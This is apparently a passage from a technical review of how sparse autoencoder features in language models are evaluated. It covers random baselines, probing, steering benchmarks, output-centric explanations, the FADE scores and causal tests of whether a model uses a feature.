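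These comparisons show which SAE scores higher, but not what the score would be if the SAE or the language model had learned nothing. They also don't show whether a simpler method would perform better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks.

### SAEs trained on random language models

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features should score badly on any test of learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each normal model and on four altered versions, where the alterations involve embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model.

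| Version | What differs from the normal model |
|---|---|
| Initial | The weights are those from before training |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance replace all the weights |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | As above, but the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back are the trained ones |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but a token enters as a new random vector each time it occurs |

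For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features, then did the fuzzing test using those explanations. In the largest model, scores for the three versions with random weights overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap in scores between trained and random weights was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues got similar results in the two models they rechecked with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

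The noise control suggests why random weights score so well. In the other versions, a given token always enters as the same vector, and random weights don't erase the differences between tokens. If an input vector is a sparse combination $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. This argument leaves out the nonlinear steps in real models. In small experiments, passing vectors through a random nonlinear network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely, so random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

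The features themselves did differ. To measure how narrow a feature is, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in those with random weights, where typical features responded to "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Only trained models had features with both high entropy and good explanations. The average score did not show this difference. Single-token features had similarly raised the median score of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model.

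Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with SAEBench. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both the untrained and trained versions of the model. Autointerp scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher.

They suggest that their autointerp results may differ from those of Heap and colleagues partly because SAEBench scores by detection rather than fuzzing. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Heap and colleagues also ran detection tests and again found similar scores for trained and random models. Heap and colleagues also used much larger dictionaries relative to the size of the activation vector. In any case, a slight gap in one layer hardly contradicts their finding.

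The probing gap is clearer, but it partly reflects the language model rather than the SAE. Ordinary probes on the activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so the trained model's activations contained more information for a probe to find. The 84% is high for a model that has learned nothing because a probe can often recognise French or Python from the tokens alone, and random weights preserve much of that information.

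TPP scores were higher for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing them, because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy. But that lower start would by itself reduce the TPP score, since it leaves less room for accuracy to fall. A more likely reason for the higher scores is that the random model's probes depend on a few tokens, such as "dentist" and "dental", so removing 20 features removes most of what they use. No one has tested this explanation.

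### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made parts of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change, so training can adjust a feature's threshold but not the direction it responds to.
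- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
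|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder also scored 0.88 on autointerp, close to the 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

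It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The summary figures use the best baseline for each metric, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 for RAVEL from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. No single baseline did well on everything. The researchers made 30 comparisons per metric across three layers of two language models, with three training runs for each SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for one-feature probing and 20 for RAVEL.

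The RAVEL scores also look closer than they are, because an edit that changes nothing already scores about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the Frozen Decoder gained 0.05, while the fully trained SAE gained 0.22. In the other two layers, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Neither kind of SAE could edit facts well there, so ties in those layers don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

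The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline and the least random. Its encoder is trained normally, so it learns what text each feature responds to, which is what autointerp tests. In the Frozen Encoder baseline, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on autointerp.

Even the restricted decoder can learn a good deal. A direction $d$ at the limit of its range has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

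where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ can be any direction at right angles to it. If $u$ represents a concept, the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out close matches but not useful partial ones.

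Their results under a tighter limit are better evidence for their view. When they required each feature to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a concept at right angles to that direction could reach only about 0.31. Yet the one-feature probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. Explained variance fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69.

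The probing scores are high because, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate texts with a given label from other texts by chance. This also helps explain why the two random controls give such different results. An SAE on a random language model can learn single-token features, which are easy to explain, but the model contains little information about more abstract concepts. A Frozen Encoder on a trained model has plenty of information available, but each feature responds to an arbitrary mixture that is hard to describe. Autointerp therefore detects the random encoder more easily than the random model, while probing detects the random model more easily.

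Korznikov and colleagues also extended their tests on artificial data by making some directions much rarer than others, as in real text. TopK, which had recovered almost all the known directions when all were equally common, now recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, although every design explained about 71% of the variance. The researchers present these results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

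### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data than one trained on the whole activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, logical entailment and text written by AI. They chose features for their SAE probes much as SAEBench does, but used 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

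The researchers asked whether someone who already had the standard classifiers would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researchers would choose the SAE probe, so adding it would lower the result from 0.89 to 0.87. This procedure prevents researchers from picking SAE probes only where they do well on the test.

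With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

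On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it never activated on the French phrase. The feature was easy to explain, but it represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

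An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value across all tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the competing method access to all tokens, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%. A weak baseline had therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent wins.

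Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a post from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They had expected sparse probes to be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training data, but ordinary linear probes did better, with nearly perfect results. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, partly because of this result.

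These experiments are strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect a concept when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones are not.

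### Steering and the choice of features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. Methods include steering with an SAE feature, simply asking for the concept in the prompt, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent English. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

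$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. Pushing a feature harder may bring in the concept but make the text incoherent, so success depends on finding the right strength. Wu and colleagues found prompting by far the most effective method, and SAEs did worse even than simple baselines.

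Scores on this test depend on both the SAE and the explanations. Wu and colleagues took features and their explanations from Neuronpedia and checked whether steering with each feature produced the concept in its explanation. If the explanation is wrong, steering can work and still score 0. Even a correct explanation of what activates a feature may not describe what the model writes when steered with it.

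Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded later in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, which proposed an output score for finding features suited to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this score in *Steering LLMs?* for what they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia explanations with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as present if this share was above a threshold. They then scored how well each feature matched each tag:

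$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, $FP$ the number with only the feature, and $FN$ the number with only the tag. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is, and with their settings it is about 53 for a tag on 5% of posts. If a feature matches 20 tagged posts, misses 30 and has no false positives, its score is 40/70, or 0.57. One false positive lowers the score to about 0.33. The method therefore favours features that almost never appear without the tag, even if they miss many tagged posts.

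They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength for each feature separately, while *AxBench* had used one strength for all. On several forums, the scores for Gemma 2 9B were about as high as the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but still below the score for prompting. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia explanations scored about as low as in the original study.

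The comparison with LoRA is not direct, because the LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s own concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved with the tags, possibly because they are simpler, so LoRA might improve too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find one.

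Their results show that poor explanations and poor choices of feature caused part of the earlier failure. On the concept rating alone, steering with their features came close to prompting, while the gap was much larger with Neuronpedia explanations. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made little difference, so matching features carefully to labelled text was enough to find many that also steer the model. The SAE's L0 also mattered little. The method needs labelled data and can only find concepts that someone has already tagged.

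### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Most of these comparisons start from a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains why SAEs do badly in them. A supervised method will often be better at detecting or steering towards a concept that people can already name and label. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. They suggest applications in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

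One dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues contained texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without detecting anything about how AI writes.

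The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the feature matched the new verdicts more often than a logistic regression probe did. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels, which SAE training doesn't use.

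But logistic regression could have led to both discoveries. The probe for AI-written text was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and the CoLA probe picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. However, the researchers had already found both problems with the SAE, so they knew what to look for when they tested the probes. SAEs also have practical advantages, because they separate the many patterns that a single probe mixes together, and sites such as Neuronpedia make their features easy to look up. Still, two cases do not show that SAEs generally find more than other methods.

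Discovery also depends much more on correct explanations than detection does. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher with labelled examples of Italian places could find the feature without reading the explanation. Someone browsing the dictionary for unexpected concepts would have only the explanation, and would probably overlook the feature.

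## Explanations that include a feature's effect on the output, 2025 to 2026

An explanation can correctly describe the text that activates a feature and still leave out how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to write words about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but it would be hard to guess one from the other. An explainer given only the activating text would describe the feature as business competition. A user who then steered with the feature to get more writing about business would probably get writing about war.

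Paulo and colleagues had already used effects to check explanations with their intervention score, as had Huang and colleagues with their causal tests on neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used effects to write explanations. They compared these with explanations from MaxAct, their name for the usual method of explaining a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly.

### VocabProj and TokenChange

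VocabProj (vocabulary projection) reads a feature's effect from the model's weights. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which turns the final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since a feature adds its decoder direction $v_f$ to the activation, multiplying that direction by the same matrix shows which tokens it favours:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

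LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this last step. The explainer writes an explanation from the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest.

In a toy model with two-entry vectors, suppose the rescaled decoder direction is (1.2, −0.5) and the rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "war", (1.5, −0.5) for "battle" and (−1, 1) for "peace". The scores are 2.4, 2.05 and −1.7, so the feature makes "war" and "battle" more likely and "peace" less likely.

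This calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output. If a feature acts mainly through later layers that respond to it, its direction may not favour any sensible group of tokens. TokenChange includes those layers by running the model:

1. The model reads 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens from the Pile, and the program records the score of every possible next token at every position.
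2. The model reads the same excerpts with the feature held at a high value.
3. The program averages the change in each token's score over all positions and excerpts.
4. The explainer receives the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list.

VocabProj takes very little compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that it needs 2.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for all the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, against 3.9 × 10¹⁶ for MaxAct with 3.2 million tokens of text. Their estimate for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³, but it appears to be too low because TokenChange needs a separate run over the text for each feature, while MaxAct records every feature in a single run. At the rate they assume for MaxAct, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations would process about 8,000 tokens, which is enough for only about eight features. TokenChange therefore takes little compute for a few features, but for a whole dictionary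 it would probably take more than MaxAct.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods in two ways. A raw ensemble puts the activating examples and the token lists into one prompt, and the explainer writes a single explanation from it. A concatenated ensemble joins the methods' separate explanations. Having a language model merge the separate explanations into a summary gave worse results.

### Testing both halves of an explanation

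For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads an explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. A sentence's activation is the feature's highest value at any of its tokens, and the explanation passes if the average activation is higher for the first five sentences than for the neutral ones. This test is lenient, because an explanation can pass if only one of its five sentences activates the feature, even slightly, as long as the neutral ones don't. Gemini is also told to make the neutral sentences unrelated to the explanation, so the test rarely catches an explanation that is too broad.

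For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the feature at each of four values, two positive and two negative. They choose values that shift the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. This produces 12 short texts. They do the same with two random features, and GPT-4o mini picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the explanation, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

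These are the pass rates for SAE features, in percent. The MLP layers are the ones that contain the model's neurons.

| Source of the explanation | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream: input | output | Gemma 2 2B, MLP: input | output | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream: input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
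| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All three, raw | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| All three, concatenated | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

On Gemma, activating text gave better results on the input test and effects gave better results on the output test. The raw ensemble beat all three single methods on both. Its advantage on the output test is larger than it looks, because some correct answers are guesses. If the judge recognises the right texts in a share $q$ of cases and guesses in the rest, the pass rate is

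$$q + \frac{1 - q}{3}$$

A pass rate of 49.2% then means $q$ is about 24%, and a pass rate of 64.9% means it is about 47%. For features in Gemma's residual stream, adding the features' effects on the output to their explanations roughly doubled the share whose steered text the judge could recognise.

The methods based on effects did not consistently outperform MaxAct on the output test, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they do so across all models and feature types. In Llama's residual stream, MaxAct was well ahead of VocabProj and level with TokenChange. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, all three methods scored between 42% and 45%.

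The researchers also tested neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every method passed the input test for at least 71% of them, but none passed the output test for more than 46%. The input rates are high partly because a neuron usually has some value on every sentence, so even a meaningless explanation would pass about half the time. An SAE feature that stays off on all ten sentences, by contrast, counts as a failure.

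The researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only explanations that had passed both tests. The two explanations were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, VocabProj gave a more general version of the same concept, and for another 23%, the explanations described different things that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the explanations had no clear connection. A blog post on this work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature that activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". The two sets of words combine in phrases like "election year".

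VocabProj and TokenChange can also explain features that seem to be dead, since neither method needs activating text. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features for which Neuronpedia had no activations and built 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens and explanations from the two methods. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. Many of the features that seemed dead had therefore only lacked suitable text. However, 73% of the successes came from a single token after the start-of-text marker, and only 12% from sentences written by Gemini. A lone token is an unusual input, so the experiment gives little evidence of when these features activate in ordinary writing.

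Both output methods describe a feature's effects as a list of tokens, which works poorly for some features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text.

### FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced four scores to separate the causes of failed explanations, which a pass rate does not distinguish. An evaluator, usually GPT-4o mini, writes or rates the texts, and the ordinary text comes from the Pile.

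| Score | What it compares | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts that the evaluator writes from the explanation, and on random texts | The explanation is wrong or too vague to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | Activations on ordinary texts with and without the concept | The concept makes little difference to the feature |
| Purity | The strongest activations and the texts that contain the concept | The feature also responds strongly to other things |
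| Faithfulness | How often the concept appears in the output as the feature's value changes | The feature doesn't cause the model to write about the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Here $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the AUROC, the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. The formula rescales it so that 0.5, the value expected from guessing, becomes a score of 0. Because of the absolute value, the formula also gives a high score to neurons that represent a concept by becoming less active. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a feature that was off on every text would get a perfect score. The software presumably treats ties differently.

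For responsiveness and purity, the evaluator rates how clearly each ordinary text expresses the concept, from 0 to 2, and the program discards the texts rated 1. Purity is the average precision of the feature as a detector. The program lowers a threshold step by step through the activations and records the precision $p_j$ and the recall $r_j$ at each step:

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

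A second meaning can lower a feature's purity a lot while barely changing its responsiveness. Suppose 10 texts contain the concept and 1,000 don't, and the feature activates most strongly on 10 of the unrelated texts, then on the 10 with the concept, then on the rest. Each text with the concept ranks above 99% of those without it, so responsiveness is 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. But purity is only about 0.33, because the 10 strongest activations are all on unrelated texts. Purity also depends on the share of texts that contain the concept, because a random ranking's purity is about equal to that share.

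For faithfulness, the model continues random texts while the program multiplies the feature's value by several factors, some of them negative. For SAE features, it multiplies the highest value seen in ordinary text. The score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs at zero and in 55% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.5. Taking the best of several factors makes the score somewhat generous, since chance variation can only raise the maximum.

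Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was explained as "belt". The sentences the evaluator wrote about belts didn't activate the feature, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity stayed high even though the explanation was too broad, presumably because sentences about trouser belts were too rare among the ordinary texts to lower them. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and had low clarity and purity. When an explanation captured a feature's main meaning but purity was low, the researchers concluded that the feature was polysemantic.

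Puri and colleagues then checked neuron explanations for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that the research organisation Transluce had chosen for high simulation scores. Many had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own explanations had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity, but they had used FADE to improve their prompts, which gave their explanations an advantage on these scores.

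The choice of evaluator also matters. Puri and colleagues compared smaller models with GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, 45% of those rated 1 and 79% of those rated 2. The 7% of 0-rated texts on which they disagreed amount to about 16,000, nearly as many as the 19,716 texts that GPT-4o rated 2. If GPT-4o mini gives many of these a 2, they count as texts with the concept and distort the purity score. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as GPT-4o mini overall, while Llama 3.2 1B gave a valid rating only 9% of the time.

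### Effects inside the model

Faithfulness counts only effects that an evaluator can recognise in the output. A feature can also act on other parts of the model, as Liu and Deng (2026) show in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They examine features using only the weights, without text or an explainer. They use the same calculation as VocabProj for the output side. To find the tokens most likely to turn a feature on, they multiply its encoder direction by the token embedding matrix.

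Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median values of one layer. The spelling rule may also exclude features whose tokens are clearly related but spelled differently, such as "week", "day" and "year".

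The change with depth is more reliable because it stayed much the same when the thresholds changed. In Gemma, semantic features are most common in the early and late layers. Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Gemma, has separate matrices for reading tokens in and for predicting them. Its early features often match input tokens but almost never match output tokens, while more than half of its final-layer features match output tokens. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that VocabProj works poorly in early layers.

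To check the method, Liu and Deng ablated semantic features on the text that activates them most and compared each with a comparable non-semantic feature. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the score of the top token on the feature's list changed more for the semantic feature.

Many of the remaining features may affect attention, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and takes the most information from the tokens that match best. If feature $i$ contributes $q_i$ to the query and feature $j$ contributes $k_j$ to the key, their match is

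$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. From the matches, Liu and Deng picked out features that direct nearly all of a head's attention to ten or fewer other features, and features that attract a lot of attention from several others. When they ablated the features that direct attention, attention in the relevant head changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they ablated comparison features. For the features that attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. The comparison features were ones without either property, so some difference was to be expected, but the ratios show that the weights do predict a real effect.

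Neither activating text nor a list of promoted tokens would reveal that a feature directs attention. An explainer given unrelated tokens may still find a theme in them, and its explanation would look like any other.

### Steering beyond a feature's normal range

TokenChange and faithfulness both measure effects by forcing a feature to a chosen value. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the choice of value matters. They steered single features, groups of features and random directions across a grid of strengths, whereas researchers often confirm an explanation by steering one feature at one strength.

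One feature of Qwen3 1.7B was on most strongly in disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions about itself while adding the feature's decoder direction at five strengths:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

A positive push made disclaimers rarer, which would not be expected if the feature's effect were to produce them. At +500 the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice about introspection. The researchers conclude that the label describes when the feature is on, not what it causes. But the evidence from Qwen is weak, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. The feature also failed the test the researchers had set in advance for a coherent switch of this kind, and they found no other coherent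 case among Qwen's 50 top-ranked features.

A disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B is a better example. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But all the answers also used a collective "we", up from 6%, which the label gave no reason to expect. Nearly 89% of these answers were free of heavy repetition. This is good evidence that a label can miss an effect, but one clear case doesn't show how common such effects are.

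Steering features one at a time can also miss what they do together. When the researchers suppressed any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder codes instead of content. Random directions that disturbed the activations about as much produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers. Separate explanations of the three features would not include this effect.

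Even a strong and coherent steering effect may have little to do with how the model normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested two published features of Gemma 2 2B that distinguish films, cities, songs and basketball players the model has learned about from ones it hasn't. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. This result seems to support the explanation that the model uses the feature as a signal that it lacks knowledge.

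They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that the published steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. Most of the effect therefore came from values the feature never had on unedited questions.

Che and Li also swapped natural values between matched questions. Let $B_1$ be the rate of declining on questions about unknown entities and $B_0$ the rate on questions about known ones. Installation copies the feature's value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity one, giving a rate of $B_{\text{in}}$. Removal does the reverse, giving $B_{\text{out}}$. The results are shares of the natural difference:

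$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{\text{in}} - B_0}{B_1 - B_0} \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_1 - B_{\text{out}}}{B_1 - B_0}$$

If the natural rates are 70% and 30%, an installation that raises the lower rate to 34% scores 0.1. A feature whose value fully determined the behaviour would score 1 on both.

| What the researchers swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
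| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the four results for the single features was clearly different from zero. The high scores for subject–verb agreement show that the method can detect SAE features that a model uses, but those scores are for a group of 147 features, so comparing them with results for single features is uneven. A larger group of entity features might also score well. The directions in the table come from the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities, not from an SAE. In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

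An explanation based on steering therefore describes what a feature can do when someone forces it on, which may differ from what it does in ordinary text.

### When activating text is enough

People who want to find or count texts about a topic only need to know when a feature is active, so an accurate explanation based on activating text is enough. For them, purity is a more useful check than faithfulness. In the early layers of a model like Llama, explaining a feature's effect on the output may also add little, because few features there have a direct effect on output tokens that can be described.

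An explanation of what a feature responds to can mislead someone who wants to use that feature to change the model's behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored high as both. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

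Checking the output may matter less for features matched closely to labelled text, like those of Jørgensen and Hansen. But most explanations of SAE features aren't based on labelled data, so comparing the activating text with the tokens from VocabProj is an easy precaution. This comparison would immediately show that the business feature promotes words about war. To claim that the model relies on a feature in normal use, a researcher would also need tests like installation and removal, using values the feature takes in ordinary text.

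## Contrasting examples and agents that test explanations, 2025 to 2026

Many explanations of features are too broad, and the usual scores rarely show it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the example texts happens to follow "Hello", the explainer will probably write "the word 'Tom'". The texts used for scoring come from the same collection, so a scorer with this explanation will predict every activation correctly. It would wrongly predict an activation on "Tom called", but the test contains no such sentence.

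### How often explanations are too broad

An overly broad explanation also fits text on which the feature is inactive, so it has high recall but low precision. Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they used token patterns from Neuron to Graph (N2G) instead.

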